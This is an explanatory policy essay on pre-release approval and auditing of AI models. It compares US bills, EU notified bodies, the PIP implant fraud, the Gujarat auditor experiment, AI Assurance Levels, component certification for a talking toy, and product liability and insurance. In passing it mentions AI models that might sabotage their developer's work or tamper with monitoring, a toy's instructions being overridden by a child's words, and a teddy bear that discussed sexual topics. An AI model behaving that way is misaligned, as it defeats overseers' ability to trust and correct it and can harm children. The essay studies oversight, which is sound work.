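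Some members of the US Congress want the government to decide whether an AI model can be released. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in December 2026 by Transformer, a news outlet on AI policy, compares three proposals, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to medical approval because a developer would need permission to release an advanced model.

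Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so its power to block a model is closer to that of a market surveillance authority, which steps in when it sees a danger. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much like the federal inspectors who work permanently at American nuclear power plants.

For the riskiest medical devices, the maker must give the FDA reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its labeled use, which usually requires clinical trials. The FDA then weighs the likely benefit to the intended patients against the likely harm. The law allows 180 days for the review, but it often takes longer because the FDA can pause the count while the maker answers questions.

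A regulator of general-purpose models couldn't ask the same question, because no label lists a model's uses and no single group of patients bears the risk. It could instead ask whether a model gives people a dangerous new capability and whether its safeguards hold. The MONITOR Act's approach would require answers to both questions for every advanced model, including those used mainly to write emails and code.

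The burden of proof is the more useful thing to borrow from medical approval. A company that wants to sell a heart valve has to show the FDA that it is safe enough, whereas a market surveillance authority usually has to find evidence against a product before it can act. Most tests of model behaviour produce poor evidence, and when the evidence is poor, whoever has the burden of proof will often lose. Strict approval would therefore hold back some harmless models, and enforcement after release would let some dangerous ones through.

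### When the delay is worth it

Let t be the length of a review in months and v the value that users lose for each month of delay. Let L be the cost of a harm that nobody can undo after release, and q the chance that the review prevents it. Leaving aside the cost of the review itself, it is worthwhile if

q × L > t × v

If a three-month review costs users €100 million a month and the harm would cost €100 billion, q has to exceed 0.3% for the review to be worthwhile. If testers would catch only half of such hazards, more than 0.6% of models would need to have one. These figures are invented, but they show why a small risk of a very large harm can justify a delay. If the worst outcome is a €10 million error that the provider can correct within a day, the review isn't worthwhile even if it is certain to catch the error.

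Delaying a model's release for review may lose less value than it seems to, because people can keep using the previous model in the meantime. But developers now release new versions every few months, so a review as long as the FDA's could finish after the model was out of date. It would also delay models that help defenders find security flaws.

Medical devices show what can happen when legislators require more outside checks than assessors can carry out. The EU's stricter device rules took effect in 2021, but an early worry was a lack of notified bodies, the organisations that assess devices, MedTech Dive reports. There were 51 by October 2025. Legislators extended manufacturers' transition deadline to 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk class. A rule requiring outside assessment of AI models before they go on the market could also be postponed, or could lead to hurried reviews.

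Most faults in a hosted chatbot don't need to be caught before release, because the provider can correct them afterwards. The case for checking first is strongest when a developer publishes a model's weights. It is also strong when a hosted model could give a user workable instructions for a weapon, because switching the model off doesn't remove the instructions from the user's computer.

A check before release can also come too late, because developers use new models internally before selling them, and a thief could steal the weights during that time. To address these hazards, the check would have to happen before internal use begins, which is earlier than product law normally applies.

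Legislators could adapt the toy rule by requiring an outside examination when later action can't undo the harm. Providers could release other models after checking them themselves, with the AI Office reading the report. The law might require an examination before a developer publishes the weights of a model above a set capability level, or before the first release of a hosted model above that level. The burden would fall heavily on open-weight developers, some of which have little money, and Europeans could still download weights published elsewhere. The rule would be easier to defend if the level were high enough to exempt most open models and the largest developers paid for much of the testing.

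## Notified bodies and AI auditors: competence, independence and capacity

If legislators required an outside examination of some AI models before release, they would need examiners. In the EU, notified bodies do this work for products, and most of them are companies that the manufacturer chooses and pays. A scandal over breast implants showed that this arrangement can fail badly. A later experiment with pollution auditors in India showed that auditors' reports can change substantially when someone else chooses and pays the auditors.

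### How a company becomes a notified body

A testing company usually starts by getting accredited. Each member state can have only one national accreditation body, such as DAkkS in Germany. This body must be non-profit and may not compete with the companies it accredits. It checks a company's staff, methods and equipment against international standards, including ISO/IEC 17065 for organisations that certify products.

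The company then asks its country's notifying authority to designate it under a particular law, such as the one on toys. A company designated to examine toys needs a second designation to examine pacemakers. The authority informs the Commission and the other member states, which normally have two weeks to object if the company is accredited and two months if the authority relied on other evidence. The authority keeps monitoring the company and can suspend or withdraw the designation. For medical devices, experts from the Commission and other countries take part in the initial assessment, and the national authority must audit each notified body at least once a year.

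The NLF bars notified bodies from making or selling the products they assess, and from consultancy that could compromise their judgement. Their managers' and assessors' pay can't depend on the number of assessments or their results. But a notified body's income depends on how many manufacturers hire it. A manufacturer can use any notified body in the EU with the right designation, and can take its next product elsewhere if the last assessment was slow or strict. In 2012, reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant modelled on one that its maker had recalled, and found a notified body that was prepared to approve it.

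### American laboratories and unannounced visits

Manufacturers choose and pay their assessors in the United States too. OSHA, the federal agency for workplace safety, requires many kinds of electrical equipment used at work to be certified by a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory. These laboratories include UL and the American branch of TÜV Rheinland, the German group that certified the breast implants. OSHA recognises and audits each laboratory and requires it to be independent of the manufacturers. For children's products, the CPSC even accepts some laboratories that belong to the manufacturer, if safeguards protect the testers from pressure.

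UL differs most from a European notified body in what it does after certification. Its inspectors visit factories unannounced, often as many as four times a year, and compare the goods on the production line with the certified design. If they don't match, UL can stop the maker from using its mark. UL still wants to keep the client, but the client has less chance to prepare for the inspection. UL's incentives were better in its early years, when fire insurers funded it. They wanted accurate results because they paid when buildings burned down.

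### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that sold silicone breast implants around the world. In 1997 it hired TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system and audited it regularly. In 2004, after the EU moved breast implants into the highest risk class, TÜV Rheinland also examined the design file.

The file described a medical-grade silicone gel, but PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel that it made itself from industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between November 1998 and November 2008, and announced every visit in advance. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that he had ordered his staff to hide the truth from the inspectors. In those ten years TÜV Rheinland never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested.

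French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, when they visited the factory after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then about 300,000 women had received PIP implants. A scientific committee advising the Commission found that the implants ruptured more often than others but found no convincing evidence of a higher cancer risk. In 2013 a French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison for fraud.

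TÜV Rheinland maintained that it had done what the law required and that PIP had deceived it too. In one sense this was true, because the documents and quality system it assessed were in order, but the documents described a product that PIP mostly didn't make.

### What the Court of Justice decided in *Schmitt*

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman, received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. PIP was bankrupt, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that its inspectors would have discovered the fraud if they had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what the medical device directive required of a notified body.

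In *Schmitt* (2017), the EU court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. It had to take all necessary steps only when there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court also held that notified bodies work to protect patients, but that national law decides whether a patient can claim damages from a notified body that failed in its duties.

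The German court then dismissed Schmitt's claim, but in 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent and liable to some of the women. Patients with the same implant and the same notified body could therefore get different results depending on where they sued.

The ruling exposed a gap in the directive. A notified body had to look harder only if it had evidence of a problem, but it was unlikely to find evidence that a competent fraudster had hidden unless it was already looking. The Commission had recommended unannounced audits in 2013, and the Medical Device Regulation, adopted a few weeks after the judgment, made them compulsory. A notified body must now audit each manufacturer every year and also make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, when it must test samples from production. For the riskiest devices it must also check, where appropriate, that the amount of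 material the manufacturer bought matches the number of devices it made. That check could have caught PIP, which was buying far too little medical-grade gel for its output. A lead auditor generally may not work on the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

These duties specify how inspections are done, but the manufacturer still chooses and pays the inspector. The five-year interval between surprise visits is also long compared with UL's practice.

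### Too few assessors

The regulation also required every notified body for medical devices to apply for a new designation under the stricter rules. This removed some weak ones, but the designated bodies, old and new, couldn't keep up with demand. By October 2022 they had received 8,120 applications from manufacturers and issued 1,990 certificates. In the same year, MedTech Europe reported that certification was taking 13 to 18 months on average, about twice as long as before. Notified bodies blamed part of the delay on incomplete applications. More notified bodies have qualified since then, but manufacturers of older devices still rely on the extended deadlines.

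A shortage of assessors can also weaken the checks, because an overloaded assessor has a reason to spend less time on each file. It does help independence a little, since a manufacturer that can't find another assessor has less power over the one it has.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether payment distorts audits comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the environmental regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor.

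Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants over two years. They randomly kept about half under the old system. For the other half, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated about a fifth of the readings, and in the second year auditors also earned more if their readings proved accurate.

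Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully for the plants in the new one, so the difference didn't come from hiring more honest people.

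Plants in the new system responded by cutting emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with those in the old one. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and repeated readings together, so its results can't separate their effects. The repeated readings were probably important. If engineers repeat a random fifth of all readings, an auditor who falsifies ten has only about an 11% chance (0.8^10) that none of the ten is repeated.

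European notified bodies are supervised more closely than the Gujarat auditors were, and a TÜV certificate is worth money because buyers trust it, so the Gujarat rate of nearly nine hidden violations in ten can't be assumed to apply to European assessors. But the experiment shows that the way auditors are paid can corrupt their reports even when they know how to measure correctly. The Commission could test a system like the experiment's on one group of products when it revises the NLF through the European Product Act, which was still upcoming in November 2026.

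An AI regulator could copy the central fund and the assignment of auditors fairly directly. The re-checks would be harder to copy, because some conclusions about AI can't be checked the way a second engineer can measure the true amount of dust in a chimney. A second team could repeat a developer's tests, or confirm that a filter was switched on, and compare the results. But two honest teams might well disagree about a conclusion such as "the risk of losing control of this model is low".

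### Article 75(1e): the Commission chooses the assessor

The AI Act has one procedure in which the provider doesn't choose its assessor. Under Article 75(1e), which the EU added in 2026, the provider applies to the Commission, and the notified body acts on the Commission's behalf. If the body does the work badly, the Commission can withdraw the task immediately.

This resembles the assignment of auditors in Gujarat, although the choice need not be random. The provider still pays the notified body directly, and the article doesn't provide for repeating a sample of the tests. The payment matters less than usual, because a provider that can't choose its assessor can't reward a lenient one with its next contract.

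The article covers very few systems, because a system must both require outside assessment under Article 43 and fall under the AI Office's supervision. The Office mainly supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with several exceptions.

| High-risk system built on the provider's own model | Outside assessment under Article 43? | AI Office supervises it? |
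|---|---|---|
| Biometric system, such as emotion recognition | Yes, if the provider hasn't fully applied the standards or prefers an outside assessment | Usually |
| System that helps run critical infrastructure | No | No |
| Hiring or education system | No | Usually |
| Regulated product, such as a symptom checker | If the product law requires it | No |

Only the biometric systems meet both conditions. For example, a developer might use its own model to build a tool that detects anger in helpline callers' voices. If the system is for the police or immigration authorities, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

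The AI Office also supervises systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. The exception for regulated products doesn't appear in that part of the article, so a symptom checker built into such a platform might be covered, though such cases would probably be rare. Nobody will need the procedure until the high-risk duties start to apply in December 2027.

### Designations for generative AI

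The amendments also added Annex XIV, a list of codes that define what each notified body may assess. One set covers kinds of system, including three types of biometric system and AI in each type of regulated product, such as toys, lifts or medical devices. Another set covers the technology and includes a code for generative AI systems, "including AI systems based on general-purpose AI models".

European law therefore already expects some notified bodies to understand generative AI. A body could use that code when examining a symptom checker built on a large language model, but no code covers a general-purpose model on its own. The Commission can add codes without new legislation, but a new code would only allow notified bodies to examine such models. It would not require providers to submit them.

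Designation under the AI Act started slowly. Few if any bodies were designated at the end of 2025, when many member states had yet to name the authority that grants designation. The European Union therefore lets notified bodies for products such as toys and medical devices assess the AI in those products under their existing designation, if an authority has checked their independence and their competence in AI. These bodies must apply for an AI Act designation by 28 January 2028. They can submit one application for both laws where the product law allows it, which should save time but won't increase the number of people who can examine a language model.

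### Four levels of AI audit

Private organisations already examine the most advanced models, mostly under contracts with the developers. Brundage and colleagues propose turning this work into a regular system of audits. The auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it decides on releases. A test of one model can mislead, because a developer may have other versions with weaker safeguards or more powerful models that only its staff use.

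The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can support.

| Level | Length | Typical access | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Test access to several versions of a model, some internal documents, a few interviews | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some access to the model's internals, test logs, safety decisions, interviews across the company | Secret models, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
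| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to models, training data and staff, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of the above, plus checks on the computing hardware and surprise inspections | Unknown methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The cost figures are loose estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced general-purpose AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count a 2025 review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, among the first AAL-1 audits. METR examined Anthropic's report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. If investment started soon, AAL-3 might follow in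 early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

TÜV Rheinland's work at PIP would rank low on this scale. At AAL-1, the auditor mostly takes the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, the auditor checks that the model it tested is the one customers use, but still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it. A similar check at PIP might have exposed the company's switch of gel. AAL-3 adds something close to the Medical Device Regulation's check on raw materials. The auditor accounts for how the company used its computing power, because a large amount of unexplained use could mean that the company has trained a model it hasn't disclosed.

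Legislators therefore need to decide what kind of failure an audit should catch. An audit at AAL-1 or AAL-2 can find carelessness, such as a safety test that nobody ran properly. Only the two highest levels would help much against a company that hides a dangerous model under commercial pressure, and these were not ready when Brundage and colleagues described them.

### The auditors promised to the White House

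On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and an internal team should check that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the controls, and a committee of independent directors should receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

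The accord created no legal duties. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Trump called it "morally binding", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The accord also set no dates. The dates came on 3 December, when the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) met the government's AI task force.

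| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Settle the minimum standards for those controls, and try to have a committee of independent directors review compliance |

Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The auditors will check what the White House statement calls "minimum internal standards", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies can hire their auditors a month before they have to settle these standards.

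An auditor chosen and paid by the company it audits has the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat's old system. Its audits could still be useful, particularly if the company's directors get the full report and the auditor can describe publicly what it was allowed to see. Companies do show outside financial auditors very sensitive records, which is somewhat encouraging. But accountants work to detailed standards, and in the United States a public oversight board inspects those who audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar board for AI auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation.

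### Who could do the work

The supply of specialists is small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that non-profits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate advanced AI at the end of 2025. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, Apollo Research had about 15 to 20, and Britain's AISI had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

A few hundred people might be enough for regular audits, because there are so few AI developers to audit, whereas medical device assessors deal with thousands of manufacturers. If 12 developers each had an annual AAL-2 audit, and each audit took ten people four months, the total would be 480 person-months a year, or 40 full-time staff. Staffing would become much harder if every new model needed an audit before release, since several companies might want the same biosecurity experts in the same week.

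Under the Code of Practice, a developer may go without an outside evaluation if it can't find a qualified evaluator. Access is a problem even for qualified evaluators. Most get the same access to a model as an ordinary customer, and the developer decides who gets more. An evaluator that publishes an embarrassing result may worry about losing access to the next model. A legal right of access would remove much of this pressure. Developers have good reasons to protect their model weights and trade secrets, so auditors would probably have to work on the developer's premises or on computers that let them run tests without copying the model.

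Independence is difficult in such a small industry. Many experts own shares in the companies they would examine, or used to work there. Rules in other fields often treat an auditor's independence as at risk when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. A firm that audited only AI developers would need at least seven equally large clients to stay below 15%. If there were 12 developers and each had one auditor, only one such firm could meet that limit, and it would audit most of the developers.

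Larger firms with other business could meet the limit more easily. TÜV Rheinland, UL and the big accounting firms know how to run audits and manage conflicts of interest, and they can hire specialists such as METR for the technical work. Brundage and colleagues suggest this kind of partnership, with a lead auditor responsible for the whole result. The danger is that the lead auditor understands the paperwork much better than the model, which is roughly what happened at PIP.

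Government institutes don't need the developers' fees, and AISI has more technical staff than the private evaluators. But they often depend on developers' voluntary cooperation, and a government that wants its own AI industry to succeed has a conflict of interest too. The institutes may be most useful for repeating a sample of the private auditors' tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

Someone other than the audited company should pay for the private audits. At $1 million each, 12 AAL-2 audits would cost $12 million a year, which the developers could easily pay into a common fund. Insurers could pay instead, as they once did at UL, if they covered enough of the possible losses to care about the audit results. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular funding model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, but they want progress on the question by the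 end of 2026, before the industry gets used to paying its own auditors.

An auditor with modest fees might also refuse to examine the riskiest models for fear that a developer would sue over a bad report. Legal protection for honest work could prevent that, but if it were too broad, people harmed by a model might be left like Schmitt, unable to claim from the auditor and with no solvent developer to sue.

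The EU could try some of this without new legislation. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Commission could use that power to have experts repeat a few randomly chosen tests from each developer's Model Report, and pay the experts itself.

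## Certifying a model as a component, and dividing responsibility along the supply chain

An auditor can examine a model thoroughly and still know little about the products that other companies will build on it. Makers of electrical parts have a similar problem. A power supply manufacturer, for example, can't know whether a customer will put its product in a printer or an arcade machine. UL handles this by certifying the part subject to written conditions, then taking those conditions into account when it examines the finished product.

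### How UL certifies a power supply

UL's best-known mark, the Listing Mark, is for complete products, while parts get the Recognized Component Mark. UL (2014) compares the two to a car and an engine, since a good engine doesn't suit every car. A recognised part may be incomplete or limited in what it can do, so it is suitable only for installation in a factory. UL tells electrical inspectors to treat a product that has only the component mark as uncertified.

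Each recognised part comes with "conditions of acceptability", which set out how a manufacturer may use it. A typical example is UL's (2018) report on an XP Power device that turns mains electricity into low-voltage current for computers and similar equipment. Without its optional cover, the power supply can run at full load in surroundings of up to 50°C, or at half load up to 70°C. UL investigated it only on circuits rated at up to 20 amps. Its output voltage is too low to give a harmful shock, but the outputs carry enough power to start a fire, so the finished product must have a fire enclosure. The product also needs an electrical enclosure and, if it is earthed, a proper earth connection for the power supply.

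An engineer who assesses a printer containing this power supply can rely on UL's work on the transformer, the insulation and the circuit board. The engineer still has to check the enclosure and the earth connection, and measure how hot the printer gets inside. If the inside reaches 60°C while the power supply is at full load, the power supply is outside the conditions set for its use and needs further evaluation, even though nothing in it is faulty. For a contactor, a heavy-duty switch, UL leaves more to the later assessment, including the distance between live parts and the enclosure and sometimes whether the contactor can survive a short circuit.

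UL also keeps inspecting the production of recognised parts. The arrangement avoids repeated testing, but it doesn't replace the assessment of the whole product. OSHA (1996) said in a letter that its programme for recognised laboratories focuses on the end product and doesn't specifically address components.

### A sheet of conditions for a toy

An assessor could divide the work on a general-purpose model in much the same way. Tests of whether the model can provide information about nerve agents would be useful for nearly every product, because building the model into a toy doesn't add to the chemistry information it can provide. The assessor would have to test the model's responses to a frightened six-year-old in the toy itself.

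Suppose a developer wants toy makers to use its model, and an independent assessor has tested it for that purpose. The sheet of conditions might look like this (the details are invented).

| Condition | How to check it | What the check can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the tested version, with no automatic upgrades | Compare the version name that comes back with each reply | Which weights are really running, if the developer hosts the model |
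| For children of six and over, with an adult to set up the toy | Inspect the packaging and go through the set-up | Who talks to the toy afterwards |
| Use the developer's child-safety instructions unchanged | Compare the texts and try to edit them through the app | Whether a child's words can override them |
| Filter both the child's words and the model's replies | Send forbidden phrases straight to the filters | How many unusual phrasings get through |
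| Switch off web search, payments, messaging and running code | Inspect the software and monitor the network traffic | Very little |
| End each conversation after 30 exchanges and clear the history | Keep talking past the limit | Very little |
| Log every blocked reply for 30 days, without voice recordings | Trigger a block and look for the entry | Whether anyone reads the log |

The limits on tools and conversation length are the easiest to verify because ordinary software enforces them. The limit of 30 exchanges, like the power supply's 50°C limit, marks how far the assessor tested, and the model may behave well beyond it. The version is harder to verify when the model runs on the developer's servers, so the toy maker would need a written commitment from the developer, preferably confirmed by an auditor.

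In Europe, the age limit would keep this model out of teddy bears like Kumma, which discussed sexual topics with testers in 2025. Toy law there treats a cuddly toy as meant for children under three, whatever the label says. A maker could instead put the model in a plastic robot for older children, or pay for the assessor to test it for younger children.

The sheet would also list the tests that must be run on the finished toy. A child's speech is harder to recognise than an adult's, and if the toy transcribes "I ate a berry" as "I hate Barry", a safe model could give a useless answer.

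### Whether safe parts make a safe product

Critics of this approach can argue that a product made from safe parts isn't necessarily safe. A power supply affects the rest of a printer in a few ways that an engineer can measure, mainly through heat and current. But almost any text given to a model can change its behaviour. If a toy maker instructs the model to play a pirate who never breaks character, that changes how the model will respond to a crying child, without altering the weights. Tools can also make a model's mistakes more serious, since misunderstanding what a child wants for Christmas matters much more if the model can place orders.

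The problem also occurs in ordinary engineering. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software treated a brief signal from the unfolding legs as touchdown and shut off the engines while the lander was still in the air. The legs worked, and the software did what its designers had specified.

The figures on a sheet of conditions can mislead for the same reason. The chance that a harmful reply reaches a child is

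P(model fails) × P(filter misses it, given that the model failed)

Suppose the model gives one harmful reply in 1,000, and the filter missed 5% of the harmful replies in its own tests. If the filter catches this model's failures as reliably as it caught the test examples, the two rates can be multiplied, and one reply in 20,000 will be harmful and get past the filter. But if the same unusual phrasing, such as a small child's word for a pill, causes both to fail, the filter could miss nearly all of the harmful replies. A toy line that gave a million replies a day would then produce close to 1,000 harmful ones instead of 50.

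Conditions on a model's certification can restrict what people add to it, just as UL doesn't approve a power supply for every possible combination. If a toy maker can't change the instructions or switch on tools, the assessor can test the exact combination of model, instructions and filters that children will use, and measure the failure rate in the toy instead of multiplying two separate figures. What the child says remains unpredictable, as it would with any talking toy.

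This answer works for narrow products but does little for a general chatbot, and even less for an agent that browses the web and installs its own tools. Conditions strict enough to make the tests meaningful would remove the features people buy these products for. Component certification is therefore mainly useful for certifying specific products built on general-purpose models.

### What the AI Act makes suppliers share

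Under Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must give companies that build on it enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can go into, the acceptable use policy, the maximum size of inputs and outputs, and information about the training data. The list doesn't expressly include test results or known failures.

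The acceptable use policy is the closest thing to UL's conditions, but the developer writes it without an independent assessor. Developers of open-source models don't have to provide the documentation unless the model has systemic risk.

Under Article 25(1), a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and so becomes responsible for it, if the company puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants would probably become a provider. It would then need information that only the chatbot's original provider has.

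The European Union rewrote Article 25(2) in 2026 to specify what the original provider must give the new provider where relevant: technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, a description of known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access, including for testing. A toy maker or its assessor would want much the same information and access.

However, the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service may be enough. The exemption is reasonable for a company that doesn't want to supply hiring tools, and a maker of power supplies can also rule out a use. But it applies even if the provider knows that many customers ignore the ban. An employer that ignores the ban takes on a provider's duties without the documents needed to fulfil them.

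Article 25(4) covers companies that supply parts for high-risk systems. The supplier and the system's provider must sign a written agreement that specifies the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The 2026 version explicitly mentions AI models. Article 25(4) has no opt-out like the one in Article 25(2), although a developer can presumably refuse to supply its model for high-risk products.

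The paragraph exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools and components, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. This will be awkward, because a developer that publishes weights for anyone to download doesn't know who uses them. A company that builds a high-risk system on such a model would have to find the developer and ask for an agreement. The licence could perhaps include the necessary commitments, but the article doesn't settle this.

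Article 25 will apply with the other high-risk duties, from December 2027 at the earliest. Many talking toys may never count as high-risk, and their makers could be left with only the documentation under Article 53. The AI Office may recommend voluntary contract terms for agreements under Article 25(4), and a sheet of conditions would fit well among those terms.

### Fire insurers and the origin of UL

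No law requires anyone to certify a model as a component, so companies would need another reason to pay for it. Fire insurers provided that reason for electrical goods. In 1893, they had William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer, inspect the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair. He then persuaded insurers to fund a small testing laboratory, which opened in 1894 and grew into UL.

Insurers learned from the laboratory's tests which wires and switches were likely to start fires. They could then refuse to insure a building with untested equipment, or charge more to cover it. This gave owners a reason to ask for tested equipment and manufacturers a reason to submit their products for testing.

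Other industries have similar histories, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. In 1896 fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association, whose model codes most state and local governments adopt. Car insurers paid for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which dates from 1959 and whose crash tests have long influenced car design.

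### The new Product Liability Directive

Insurers only put pressure on a manufacturer if the manufacturer has to pay for the harm its products do. In the EU, whether it has to pay depends largely on *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces the 1985 product liability rules. Member states have to apply it from 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

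The directive counts software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs on the supplier's servers. It leaves out free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A toy maker that builds such software into a toy is liable for it.

The maker of a defective component is liable along with the maker of the finished product if the component made the product defective. A family whose child was hurt by following a talking toy's advice could therefore sue the toy company, the model's developer or both. The developer has a defence if the defect came from the toy's design or from the toy maker's instructions to the developer.

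A sheet of conditions could be important evidence here. The developer could point to it if the toy maker had left out a required filter, but would find it much harder to blame the toy's design if the toy maker had met every condition.

If a claimant shows that a product violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. Ignoring a voluntary sheet of conditions wouldn't trigger this presumption. Courts will have to decide how far the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models count as mandatory safety requirements of this kind.

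Claimants also get help with evidence. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that courts can order companies to present disclosed evidence in an understandable form. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Model developers may well try this defence because a model's behaviour is so hard to predict, but Finland does not allow it.

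The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and lost data, but not ordinary financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. An applicant rejected by a biased program would also need a different kind of claim.

The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with claims based on fault, but withdrew it in 2025. In an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Parliament is divided over reviving the idea. A Green member, pointing out that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, argued for stricter rules.

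### Where the directive applies

Many countries are late in adopting the new rules. Reed Smith reports that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed their laws by August 2026 and that twelve other countries, including Germany, had drafts. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's new law covers apps, software and AI systems from 9 December.

In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a law that would take effect on 1 January 2027, about three weeks after the deadline (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), the Austrian government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. In August, Reed Smith found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

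In countries that miss the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive to sue a private company, although courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible. Where the new rules are in force, they cover only products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A talking toy that reached the shops in November stays under the old rules, which don't clearly treat software as a product.

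### How insurers are responding to AI

Greater liability should make insurers more interested in how companies test their AI, but so far many American insurers have prepared to stop covering AI. Most business policies don't mention AI and so probably cover it, which lawyers call "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). In January 2026, the Verisk subsidiary that writes the standard forms many American insurers use introduced optional clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI.

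Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three clauses, one of which removes cover for injuries and property damage caused by a company's products or completed work. A toy maker with that clause in its policy would itself have to pay such claims over an AI toy.

CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers applied to use AI exclusions in 2026 and that state regulators approved over 80% of such requests. These figures don't show how many customers have lost cover, because insurers may not use every exclusion regulators approve. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal, expects the exclusions to spread quickly but thinks some insurers will charge extra for AI risks instead of excluding them.

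A few insurers already assess AI risks themselves, which is closer to what UL's founders did. Munich Re evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgages and insures its performance. Beazley asks companies how they manage AI before covering them. But CSIS puts the upper limit for such policies at $25–50 million per customer, far too little for the largest developers. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, about a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a single copyright case.

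CSIS identifies a lack of information as the most basic obstacle. Insurers can't see which models a company runs, what it uses them for or whether its safeguards exist. Component certification would help, because an insurer could ask a toy maker whether its toy uses a recognised model within the conditions, and price the policy accordingly.

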